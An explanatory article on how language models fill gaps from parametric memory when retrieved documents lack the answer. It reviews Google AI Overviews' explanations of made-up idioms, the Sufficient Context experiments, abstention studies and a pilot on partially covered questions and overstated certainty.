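# How Language Models Fill Gaps from Memory When Retrieved Evidence Is Thin

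## What gap-filling is and where the missing detail comes from

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Many products now give the model a question and a handful of documents, then present its output as an answer drawn from those documents. Often the documents lack a detail that such an answer would normally include, and the model supplies it anyway, without wording it any differently from the rest. Gap-filling is adding a claim from training or guesswork where the supplied text contains nothing on the point. An unsupported claim is any claim that the supplied text does not establish. Many such claims are true, which is partly why readers rarely notice them.

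### Google's explanations of invented sayings

Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results, are a well-known public example. In April 2025 people noticed that they could type an invented sentence into Google, add the word "meaning", and get an explanation of it as an established saying. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reported one Bluesky user's example, "You can't lick a badger twice". According to the overview, this meant that you can't deceive someone a second time after tricking them once. When Engadget tried "You can't golf without a fish", the overview described it as a riddle or play on words about having the right equipment, and added that a golf ball "might be seen as a 'fish' due to its shape". The blogger Simon Willison made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got an explanation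 about good intentions and large destructive events.

The web held almost nothing on these phrases. In one test, the results page showed a notice that Google had found no match for the exact words, according to Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025). Links to sources did not help much either. When reporters at the news outlet SAN searched for "milk the thunder meaning", the overview cited an article on odd English phrases that explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" but never mentioned milking thunder, according to SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*.

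Google told Android Authority that for nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in "the limited web content available", and that an overview sometimes also appears to give helpful context. It called such cases "data voids" and said it had rolled out improvements to keep overviews from appearing on them. *AI Overviews*, a Google blog post from May 2024, had already used the term for the query "How many rocks should I eat?", which practically nobody had searched for before screenshots of the answer spread. Google's reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the system would respond to thin evidence with a confident explanation instead of showing none.

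Some of this has changed. In October, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* that overviews still often appear when Google cannot match a query to any page. For a random string of letters, though, the overview now contained a note that the query might be a typo or random keyboard input, and a question about what the user had meant. Schwartz thought he had been seeing this for a while, so the change is hard to date. Gibberish is also easier to recognize than a grammatical fake proverb, which looks much more like a real query.

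The problem can also occur without a data void. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, and another 4.1% conflicted with the cited pages. For example, one overview included the claim that Coachella tickets were sold on AXS, a ticket site that none of its sources named. These figures are probably too high because the study's software did not read social media or video pages. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Some of the remaining claims, such as live weather readings, came from Google's own data feeds rather than the model's memory. That still leaves a fair number of claims with no visible origin, on topics that many pages cover.

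### Prediction, memory and context

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token (the most probable, or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities), adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. Each round must produce a token. One token ends the answer, but it is very improbable in the middle of a sentence.

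These probabilities depend on the model's parametric memory and its context. During training, developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a huge collection of text well. Much of the information in that text can then be recovered from the weights, but without a record of where it came from. This stored information is the parametric memory. The context is the text the model is currently processing: the question, any instructions, any documents, and the answer so far.

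In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context before the model writes its answer. Xu and colleagues describe AI Overviews as closer to this design than to a chatbot working from memory alone, because a custom version of Google's Gemini model runs together with the search ranking and Google's database of facts. But a model using RAG still has its parametric memory, which cannot simply be turned off because the weights that hold a company's founding year also hold English grammar.

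A base model is trained only to predict text, so it may well continue a user's question with more questions, as a quiz page would. Instruction tuning is further training that makes a base model respond to requests as an assistant. It can also teach abstention, declining to answer or stating that the material does not cover the point. Mostly, though, it makes the output take the form of a reply, sometimes when the user did not want one. *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) describes a user who searched for the phrase "you mean a lot to me" and felt that the overview was flirting back.

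### One gap, step by step

In this invented example, the context holds one short document about a company called Harlow Instruments. The document states that Harlow moved from Leeds to York in 2003 and employs 140 people. This is sufficient context (context that allows a definite, plausible answer) for a question about staff numbers, but not for one about Harlow's age. A user asks for a short profile, and the model has so far written "Harlow Instruments is a York company founded in". The probabilities for the next word might look like this, with invented numbers and each year counted as one word.

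| Possible next word | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 9% |
| 2003 | 7% |
| 1992 | 6% |
| All other years together | 71% |
| A place, such as "Leeds" | 4% |
| "an", as the start of "an unstated year" | 0.3% |
| Anything else | 2.7% |

No single year reaches 10%, so the model's information about the date is weak. But the years together have 93%, so some year is nearly certain to follow. If the software picks the most probable word, the answer will read "founded in 1987". To produce "an unstated year" instead, the model has to generate "an" at 0.3%, then "unstated" at, say, 10%, and then "year" at, say, 95%. The product is about 0.03%, roughly 300 times less than the probability of "1987".

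The numbers would come out this way because of how people write. People who type "founded in" almost always have a year or a place ready, since those who don't know the year leave the clause out. Hardly anyone writes "founded in an unstated year", so the training text contains very few admissions of ignorance at that point in a sentence, whatever the company.

Most of the trouble therefore starts when the model writes "founded in". Before that, it could have written "with 140 employees" instead, or stopped and noted that the document gives no founding year. After "founded in", any continuation that avoids an unsupported year is clumsy. Instruction tuning can make the model more likely to avoid adding one, and a model that drafts and revises before it shows an answer can delete the clause. If the year stays, it becomes part of the context, and later sentences may build on it.

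Training and the text so far both push a model towards a complete and confident continuation. "Fluency pressure" is a working label for this combined push, not an established technical term.

If the software draws words at random instead of always taking the most likely one, different runs will give different years. *AI Overview is still 'yes, and'-ing completely made up idioms* describes how two PC Gamer writers got different answers when they asked Google about "Never cook a processor next to your GPU". One answer was about pairing a weak processor with a powerful graphics card, and the other warned against the discredited trick of repairing a graphics card in the oven. Such variation suggests that the model has no settled fact to recall, but it doesn't prove it, because the search step may also have fetched different pages each time. SAN saw the cited sources change completely when it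 repeated a search.

### Where the year comes from

The filled-in year may be a recalled fact. If the document had been about Siemens, the training text would have contained 1847 near that name many times, and the model might have given that year 95% of the probability.

The missing detail may also be inferred from the source. If the document said that Harlow celebrated its 25th anniversary in 2012, the model could subtract to get 1987, and most people would accept that the document establishes the year. Looser inferences are closer to guesses. In the table, 2003 has a good chance simply because it is the only year in the document, although it is the year of the move. Xu and colleagues had to make this distinction when they graded an overview that gave 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars. No source stated that, but one gave the time for the 2025 ceremony and another gave the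 show's usual length. They classed the claim as consistent with its sources, though a stricter grader could have called it unsupported. Its category, for claims with inferred or less specific support, made up 4.4% of all claims.

Or the year may be a value typical of the class. Small British instrument makers often date from the second half of the twentieth century, so 1987 looks plausible even if it is wrong. The explanations of invented sayings seem to combine typical content with inference. Android Authority's *Here's what's going on with Google's funny explanations of made-up expressions* (2025) argued that the logic behind them is easy to see. "Twice" suggests a second attempt, and explanations of proverbs usually contain a short moral about human behaviour.

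Having to finish a half-written sentence explains only part of this. In *FFE-HALLU*, Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) showed six models 200 fabricated Persian sayings and asked, in a yes-or-no question, whether each was genuine. The models had no documents to summarise and could reject a saying with one word. They still accepted many as real, with averages of 14.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 83.25% for Google's small open model Gemma3-27B. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 3.5% of the fakes under one phrasing and 63% under the opposite one, which looks more like a bias towards one answer than a judgement about the sayings. Still, the results suggest that models can mistake an invented phrase for a remembered one when it has the form of a real saying.

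A reader cannot tell from the words "founded in 1987" whether the model recalled the year, worked it out or guessed.

### Supported is not the same as true

Suppose that Harlow really did open in 1987, and that it has cut its staff to 90 since someone wrote the document. The four combinations then look like this:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the document** | Harlow moved to York in 2003 | Harlow employs 140 people |
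| **Unsupported by the document** | Harlow opened in 1987 | Harlow opened in 1992 |

The top right cell is easy to forget. A Super Bowl advertisement for Gemini included a product description that put Gouda at 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption. A travel blogger called the figure plainly false, and a Google executive replied that several websites repeat it, SAN reported. Both can be right, because a model can accurately repeat an error from its sources.

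The bottom left cell, for answers that are correct but don't follow from the source, causes more confusion, and inconsistent terminology makes it worse. Hosseini and colleagues, following earlier work on summaries, call such content "factual hallucination". *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) uses the same phrase for wrong answers and calls the bottom row "grounding violation". Correct but unsupported answers are not rare. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, who work for CustomGPT.ai, a company that sells document assistants, asked three commercial assistants questions that the assistants' documents did not answer. Of the 74 answers the assistants attempted, 45 were correct.

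### When memory is welcome

Parametric memory is a good source when someone asks a chatbot what year Siemens was founded, or pastes in an article and asks for background the article lacks. But the user or the product may have set a rule that limits which sources the model can use. Do Rosario and colleagues describe the usual rule for document assistants as "answer from my documents or say you cannot". An unsupported founding year breaks this rule even if the year is right. AI Overviews fall under a similar rule, since Google presents them as showing information backed up by top web results.

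Many requests come with no explicit rule. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give the example of a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model responds that he is fictional and has no real address. A grader would mark this as an error in a test of summarisation but not in a test of general knowledge. Liu and colleagues want every test to state its "conflict policy", meaning which source takes precedence when sources disagree. A missing founding year is a slightly different problem, because nothing in the document contradicts 1987. Their definition counts a claim as a hallucination only if it is false. Checked against the Harlow document alone, "founded in 1987" is unknown, so it would not count as a hallucination under that definition, although Do Rosario and colleagues would penalise it.

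The stricter view seems right for an assistant that is supposed to stick to its documents. If a system answers from memory when its memory is correct, Do Rosario and colleagues argue, it will also do so when it has no correct memory to draw on, as with a firm's internal records. Where the rule is unclear, the model can often serve both purposes by labelling the addition, for example by saying that the document gives no founding year but that, from general knowledge, it is probably 1987.

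## Google's experiments with contexts that do not contain the answer

The document about Harlow Instruments was enough to answer a question about staff numbers but not one about the company's age. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which came largely out of Google, formally defines this distinction and uses it to sort the answers of several language models. Its best-known finding is that some models answered "I don't know" less often when given retrieved text. The models date from 2024, so the numbers are out of date, and newer experiments support only part of the finding.

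### The definition

A context is sufficient for a question if and only if the question has at least one plausible, definitive answer given the information in the context. A plausible answer is one that could answer this kind of question, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a location. A context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate this with the question of which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, but one that only explains that 404 errors come from mistyped addresses and deleted pages is not, even though it is on topic.

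Finding the answer may take several steps, but the context has to contain the links between them. If a question asks where Bob was born, a context that includes only his mother's birthplace, New York, is insufficient. It becomes sufficient if it also includes the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Ordinary background knowledge can help resolve an ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

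An older test, entailment, checks whether the context establishes a known answer. A context that passes this test is sufficient, but a sufficient context can fail it by supporting a different answer, perhaps because two people share a name or because the answer key is wrong. A sufficient context can therefore be false. The definition of sufficiency doesn't require a known answer, so it also works in a product, where users' questions come without an answer key.

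### The rater, the questions and the grading

Joren and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts in bulk. They prompted it to list the smaller questions it needed to answer, answer each one, and then output 1 if the context was sufficient or 0 if it was insufficient. On 115 pairs of questions and contexts that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model's accuracy was 93% with one worked example in the prompt and 87% without it. An entailment model that was given the correct answer reached 82.6%, and simply searching the context for that answer reached 80.9%.

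That is a good result for a single prompt, though 115 cases is a small sample. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) later tested methods on matched pairs, built for example by swapping one necessary passage for a related but useless one, and measured how often each method rated the sufficient side higher. A frontier model asked directly whether the evidence was enough scored 78.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The two percentages measure different things, but the lower one is a reason not to assume 93% everywhere.

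The main experiments used three sets of questions. FreshQA supplied 452 questions about facts that change over time, together with web pages that people had chosen to support the answers. Musique supplied 500 questions that take two to four steps to answer, each with 20 text snippets. HotpotQA supplied another 500, some with one step and some with several, and the researchers retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each. They cut every context to 6,000 tokens. The rater labelled 77.4% of the FreshQA contexts sufficient, compared with about 45% for Musique and 44% for HotpotQA.

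Gemini also graded each answer against the answer key as correct, wrong (which Joren and colleagues call a hallucination) or an abstention, such as "I don't know" or an empty reply. The grading did not consider whether the context supported the answer. If a model recalls the right founding year for a company whose document doesn't mention it, the answer counts as correct. The share of wrong answers therefore understates how often models filled gaps from memory.

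### Fewer abstentions with documents

Joren and colleagues report these abstention rates:

| Model | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

A model should abstain less often once it has been given the answer. Abstaining less is a problem if the documents lack the answer, and these figures don't isolate that case.

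The comparison has other problems. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, and a model without documents has good reason to decline questions whose answers depend on the date. Claude's 52% cannot be its abstention rate over all the questions in any of the three sets. With documents, it answered roughly 64% of FreshQA, 55% of Musique and 51% of HotpotQA correctly, which leaves less than 52% for abstentions in each. The 52% probably covers only the questions with insufficient context, so it and the 84.1% may describe different questions. An often-repeated comparison from Rashtchian and Juan has the same problem. They write that wrong answers from Gemma, a smaller Google model, rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context, but the first number covers all questions and the second only those with insufficient context.

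The prompt probably also contributed. It instructed the models to answer using only the search results, included a warning that some results might be irrelevant, and required the reply to end with "The answer is:". It did not offer "I don't know" as an option. A model can still abstain after "The answer is:", but doing so is awkward, as it is after "founded in".

The 115 hand-labelled cases show more clearly what happens when the documents fall short, though they include no comparison with answering without documents. In the 52 cases with insufficient context, the five models tested abstained 50% to 73% of the time and answered wrongly 15% to 40% of the time. So the models could often recognize a gap, but not reliably.

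### Does any context raise confidence?

Joren and colleagues raise the possibility that abstention fell because of the models' "increased confidence in the presence of any contextual information". GPT-4o's three-point drop in abstention fits this explanation poorly, and newer experiments contradict the claim that any contextual information has this effect.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on 300 questions about recent additions to the video game Minecraft. The searchable pages all predated these additions, and the researchers found no sign that the models had learned about them in training. One question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides, but the pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Without retrieval, the models said they didn't know an average of 17.1% of the time. With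 five retrieved passages, none of which contained the answer, the average rose to 56.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 3.7% to 71.3%.

Part of this rise in abstention reflects strict grading. A model that denied that copper horse armour exists did not count as abstaining, and such denials fell from 32.4% to 13.8% of responses when the models had documents. But abstention still rose when Thakur and colleagues counted denials as abstentions. *MuninAI* (2026) also reports that adding a fixed set of retrieved abstracts to the context raised abstention from 22.6% to 74.9% for Qwen3.6 and from 4.0% to 49.8% for Qwen3.8, two recent models from Alibaba. This was not an overall improvement, because the models also declined questions they could have answered from memory.

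The documents' content seems to matter more than their mere presence. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) come closest to testing this directly in *CLADE*. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions about drugs and diseases, with "Not enough information to tell" among the options, and asked each question with and without a page about the drug. A page that mentioned neither the disease nor its broader category raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points. A page that gave only the category, such as "hyperlipidemia" when the answer was "familial hyperlipidemia", raised it by 14.7 points.

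These two groups of pages went with different questions, so Rayeed and colleagues also compared edited pages on the same questions. They made two versions of each of 130 pages that named the right disease. In one, they removed every sentence that mentioned the disease, and in the other, they replaced the disease with its category. Abstention was 17.4 points lower with the category version. The researchers also repeated the main test with questions about which species eat or pollinate which others. Abstention was slightly lower with a page that gave only the broader group than with no page.

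A plausible reading is that these models decline when the context obviously lacks the answer but guess when it comes close to containing it. This could reconcile the results with those of Joren and colleagues, whose insufficient contexts often held only some of the facts in a chain. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) also found that models more easily refuse to answer from unrelated passages than from on-topic ones.

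Models may abstain less often when given more text. When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two further rounds of search, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%. They could not separate the effect of the extra passages from that of the new search queries and prompts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models on questions about things absent from their documents. Seven models kept invented answers below 10% with 32,000 tokens of context, but none did with 200,000.

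Abstention is also an unreliable measure of confidence. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, gave small models ten irrelevant documents per question. The models refused many questions they could have answered without the documents, yet were strongly overconfident in the answers they gave, so the effect of context can't be described as a simple increase in confidence.

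Instructions and answer formats make a large difference too. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, had three small models fill in a form with a field for "answer" or "abstain". The models were told to abstain if the context was not enough, and they answered at most 3% of questions whose documents lacked the answer. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases, but the models still answered between 40% and 99.3% of them. The tests used different questions and documents, so the form may not be the main reason for the gap. But it does make the model decide whether to answer as a separate step, instead of while writing the answer.

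Setiawan also planted a false answer in one passage, and the models then answered 41.6% of the questions. Such a passage meets the definition of sufficient context, so a check for sufficiency would not reject it.

### Right answers from insufficient documents

The large models in the 2024 experiments answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the rater had labelled the context insufficient. Joren and colleagues looked through these cases and found several causes.

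Some correct answers were partly luck. One question asks which band has more members, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie, and a random guess has a fair chance of being right. In other cases, the model combined information from the documents with what it remembered. A question about the film *Claudine's Return* asks which role its star played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context listed the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model had to fill that gap from memory, and it happened to be right. The remaining categories include ambiguous questions where the model guessed the intended meaning, questions that required long chains of reasoning, and mistakes by the rater or the grader.

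Joren and colleagues believe that knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers. GPT-4o, for instance, answered 48% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no documents. But some correct answers remained after the researchers removed the questions a model could answer without documents, perhaps because an insufficient document can still contain the one fact the model lacked.

Rater errors may matter more than the 93% accuracy suggests. On the hand-labelled cases, the rater wrongly called 6.5% of the sufficient contexts insufficient. If it did so at the same rate on FreshQA, where most contexts were sufficient, then more than a fifth of the contexts it called insufficient held the answer. On HotpotQA the share would be only about 5%. Models answered correctly in just 8–23% of the cases that humans labelled insufficient. Those questions were deliberately hard, so the lower range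 doesn't show that the higher one is wrong, but it shows how much the figure depends on the questions.

### Deciding when to answer

To decide when a system should abstain, Joren and colleagues use selective generation, which combines the rater's sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether its answer is correct. They rejected abstaining whenever the rater finds the context insufficient, because that would discard the correct answers models give in those cases.

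Google's researchers sampled 20 answers to each question from the small Gemma model and repeatedly asked it whether an answer was correct. That many queries would have cost too much with Gemini and GPT-4o, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. A cheaper rater called FLAMe judged whether the context was sufficient. It read the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labelled the whole context sufficient if any chunk was, so it could miss an answer whose parts lay in different chunks.

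A logistic regression then turned the two signals into one score. In simplified form, the estimated probability that an answer is right is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency, and sufficiency is 1 or 0. The numbers a, b and c come from fitting the formula to questions with known results. With invented values of −2, 3 and 1.5, it would give:

| Question | Confidence | Context sufficient? | Estimated chance of being right |
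|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow's staff numbers | 0.80 | Yes | 87% |
| Harlow's founding year | 0.80 | No | 60% |
| Siemens's founding year | 0.95 | No | 70% |

The operator picks a threshold. At 65%, the system answers the questions about Harlow's staff and about Siemens, and abstains on Harlow's founding year. At 75%, it answers only the staff question. A higher threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, but should raise the share of answers that are correct.

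Compared with using confidence alone, adding the label improved accuracy by over 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA at the strictest settings, and by over 5% for Gemini when it answered around 70% of the questions. On Musique, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the regression gave the label no weight, so accuracy did not improve.

The method depends on useful confidence estimates, which can fail when the context is a near miss. Rayeed and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to right and wrong choices. On pages with the exact disease, a right answer had the higher probability in 73–87% of comparisons. On pages with only the category, this fell to 59–72%, where 50% is chance. The method also aims for correct answers whether or not the context supports them, so it would pass the Siemens answer, which breaks the documents-only rule that Do Rosario and colleagues describe.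 An assistant under that rule instead needs to abstain whenever the context is insufficient.

Another option is to search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that keeps searching for sufficient context before it answers. Searching again makes sense when the collection contains the answer. But in the Minecraft test, which used a different system, the extra rounds raised accuracy on answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3% and made models worse at acknowledging missing information.

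### Training models to say "I don't know"

Joren and colleagues also tried to teach abstention directly. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on 2,000 questions with contexts. In one version, every question kept its normal answer. In the other two, they replaced 400 answers with "I don't know", either at random or only where the context was insufficient. The results on HotpotQA were:

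| Training | Llama: abstained | Llama: wrong | Mistral: abstained | Mistral: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40.4% | 22.8% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Normal answers only | 27.6% | 33.0% | 0% | 56.6% |
| 400 random "I don't know" | 28.6% | 32.2% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| 400 "I don't know" for insufficient contexts | 30.4% | 31.6% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

Adding "I don't know" examples to the fine-tuning data helped a little compared with using only normal answers, but every fine-tuned model abstained less than the original. In their conference slides, *Sufficient Context*, Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025) called the approach "not a good solution".

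The training data is a likely reason. About 56% of the HotpotQA contexts were insufficient, which is about 1,100 of the 2,000 examples. Even the most targeted version of the data replaced the answer with an abstention in only 400 of these. The other 700 or so still trained the model to give an answer that its context didn't support. The researchers also kept the saved version of each model that gave the most correct answers, so abstaining earned no credit.

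Other training methods make models abstain more often, but can also make them decline questions they could have answered. In tests by Thakur and colleagues, Trust-Align 3B abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the questions that could be answered from the searchable pages. Zhou and colleagues found that one common form of "I don't know" training increased unnecessary refusals, while training on a mixture of helpful and unhelpful documents reduced them.

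## Questions that the supplied material answers only in part

People often ask several things at once, and the supplied material may answer only some of them. Joren and colleagues labelled each context as either sufficient or insufficient, so a context that answers two parts of a three-part question counts as insufficient. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) scores each part separately instead. It is a small pilot by an independent researcher, on two models much less capable than the leading ones, but it separates two errors that a single score combines: answering a part that the material doesn't cover, and overstating an answer that the material does contain.

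### Thirty cases with known gaps

Mohammadi wrote five three-part questions about UK immigration, studying abroad and software. One asks whether an overseas degree qualifies someone for a course, what English test score they need, and whether an average of 70% is enough. For each question he supplied six combinations of reference text: the text for each part alone, for the first and second parts, for the first and third, and for all three. Across the resulting 30 cases, the material covers 50 of the 90 parts and leaves 40 uncovered.

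He tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. He ran every case five times because results had varied in earlier trials, even though he had set the software to pick the most probable token every time, which should give stable output. One case came out the same way in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite way in all three runs six days later.

Haiku 4.5 also judged every part. On a part that the material doesn't cover, a model should make no claim. It can say nothing, say "I don't know" or suggest asking someone else. On a part that the material does cover, it should answer from the material without adding any facts. An added claim counts as unsupported even if it is true or comes with a hedge, as in "I don't know, but it usually depends on X". Mohammadi left refusals on safety or policy grounds out of the error rates, because otherwise a model that refused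 a lot would look careful.

### The health surcharge

Most people who apply for a UK visa have to pay the immigration health surcharge. In Mohammadi's question, the user asks whether they must pay it, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the cover extends to their family. In the version with a gap in the middle, the material includes the duty to pay and a rule that dependants have the same entitlement to the National Health Service (NHS) as the main visa holder, but nothing on what the payment buys.

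Under the rule, the family has the same healthcare entitlement as the applicant, but the rule doesn't specify what that entitlement is. It could cover only discounted treatment, or only emergency treatment. It is still tempting to answer that healthcare is now free for the whole family, because each step towards that answer is small. People who pay a health charge presumably get healthcare in return, the family gets whatever the applicant gets, and the user has already used the word "free". Mohammadi's design called for a tempting but unsupported answer of this kind in the partial versions.

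In reality the tempting reply is partly right. According to the UK government's page *Pay for UK healthcare as part of your immigration application*, people can use the NHS free of charge from the date their visa starts, but they still pay for services such as prescriptions, dental treatment, eye tests and assisted conception. Under Mohammadi's rules, a judge would grade some invented replies to the middle part like this:

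| Invented reply | Verdict | True in reality? |
|---|---|---|
| "The material doesn't cover this." | Correct | Yes |
| "You can then use the NHS free of charge." | Unsupported claim | Broadly, with exceptions |
| "I'm not certain, but treatment is usually free." | Unsupported claim | Broadly, with exceptions |
| "All your healthcare is then free." | Unsupported claim | No |

The second reply would be useful to many applicants. But visa rules change and vary with the applicant's status, so an answer from memory may be out of date or wrong for the person asking.

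### What one instruction changed

The default prompt told the model that it was an advisory assistant and introduced the text as its reference material. The second version added an instruction to "answer only from the reference material above" and, where the material did not cover part of the question, to admit this for that part. With Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the results were:

| | Haiku, default | Haiku, instructed | Llama, default | Llama, instructed |
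|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts answered with an unsupported addition | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

By default, Haiku made a claim on 140 of 196 uncovered parts, and Llama did so on 161 of 178. Haiku's rate varied a lot by topic. It was 40% for family rights and 97% for using a coding tool to automate job applications. Llama's rate was at least 85% on every topic. With the instruction, most of Llama's remaining gap-filling came from two topics, the health surcharge (a rate of 16%) and job automation (13%).

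A fall from 71% to 0% suggests that these models can identify what is missing, since only the rule about how to use the reference texts changed, while the weights, questions and texts stayed the same. The default prompt didn't rule out other knowledge, and someone who hands an adviser a leaflet usually wants the adviser's own knowledge as well. Much of the gap-filling in the default runs therefore seems to come from treating reference material as a starting point, which the models could stop doing when instructed. When Llama stopped, however, it also left 7% of the covered parts unanswered.

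The instruction forbade outside knowledge and gave the model an acceptable way to respond to a gap, which probably makes it more likely to begin a sentence by admitting the gap. Setiawan's experiment with three small models gives some idea of how much each part contributes. The simplest prompt told the models to use only the context and contained no rule about when to abstain, but the response form still offered "abstain" as a choice. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B answered fewer than 4% of the questions whose documents lacked the answer, so for them the context-only rule and the "abstain" option were nearly enough to prevent such answers. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% of these questions on one of the two question sets, and an explicit rule to abstain cut that to 1%.

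Near-zero rates can't be expected everywhere. Mohammadi's reference texts are short, and each gap matches one part of the question. The open models that Chen and colleagues tested often answered despite a similar instruction. *RefusalBench*, by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, tested whether models refuse to answer from flawed context, and even frontier models scored below 50% accuracy on tasks with several documents.

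### Strengthening

Once the models had the instruction, they rarely added new facts. Most of the remaining errors were cases of strengthening, which means restating a source more firmly than its author wrote it. Mohammadi gives these examples:

| In the material | In the answer |
|---|---|
| "many job sites prohibit bots" | "No" |
| "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" | "you need explicit consent" |
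| "most programmes require 6.5" | "the score needed is 6.5" |

An applicant with a score of 6.0 might read the last answer and give up on a programme that would have accepted them. Strengthening is also harder to catch than an invented figure, because someone who checks the answer against the material will find 6.5 there and may well stop looking. Often the model has reduced a qualified statement to a yes or no, which is understandable when the user has asked a yes-or-no question.

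Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found that models strengthen claims even in tasks that have no gap to fill. They gave models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports and asked for a paraphrase, a version in the style of The New York Times, or a simpler version for patients. One radiology sentence gave a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase stated it as the cause. Across five models, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases of scientific findings expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most of the models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

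Larger models were not reliably better at preserving the certainty of findings. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the findings it rewrote as news and strengthened 31.7%, so it strengthened claims more often than it weakened them. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1% in the same task but strengthened only 15.1%, so it weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them.

Repeated paraphrasing can make a model overstate certainty more often. Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of a sentence from a radiology report in 20% of cases when it paraphrased the sentence once, and in 40% by the fifth round of paraphrasing its own output. This matters for any system in which one model summarises another model's summary.

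The recalled facts that fill gaps in the evidence probably don't explain why models also make claims sound more certain. Belem and colleagues asked the models how far they agreed with each scientific claim and found almost no relationship between agreement and the change in certainty. If the models were strengthening claims because they remembered them as true, the two should have risen together. Habits of wording, such as the confident style of science journalism, are a more likely explanation, though the experiments did not establish a cause.

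Instructions also do less to prevent strengthening than to prevent gap-filling. Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, include nothing unsupported, and preserve the original degree of certainty. These constraints cut the share of outputs that changed the degree of certainty from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions. The constraint about certainty made strengthening and weakening about equally common.

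A general request for accuracy may make a chatbot's answer less accurate. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* describes an analysis of 4,900 summaries of research papers, in which chatbots overgeneralised twice as often when asked for accuracy as when asked for a simple summary.

### A second judge

How often Mohammadi's instructed models strengthened the material depends heavily on the judge. He regraded all the answers with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model from the same company. In this table, the Haiku judge's figure comes first and the Sonnet judge's second.

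| Answers | Parts handled correctly | Covered parts with an unsupported addition | Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, default | 54% → 30% | 25% → 56% | 71% → 85% |
| Llama, default | 44% → 32% | 26% → 41% | 90% → 93% |
| Haiku, instructed | 99% → 90% | 2% → 17% | 0% → 2% |
| Llama, instructed | 87% → 81% | 8% → 19% | 6% → 9% |

The instruction has a large effect on gap-filling under both judges. However, the rate at which the instructed Haiku adds to covered parts depends on the judge. It is a negligible 2% under one judge and 17%, or about one answer in six, under the other.

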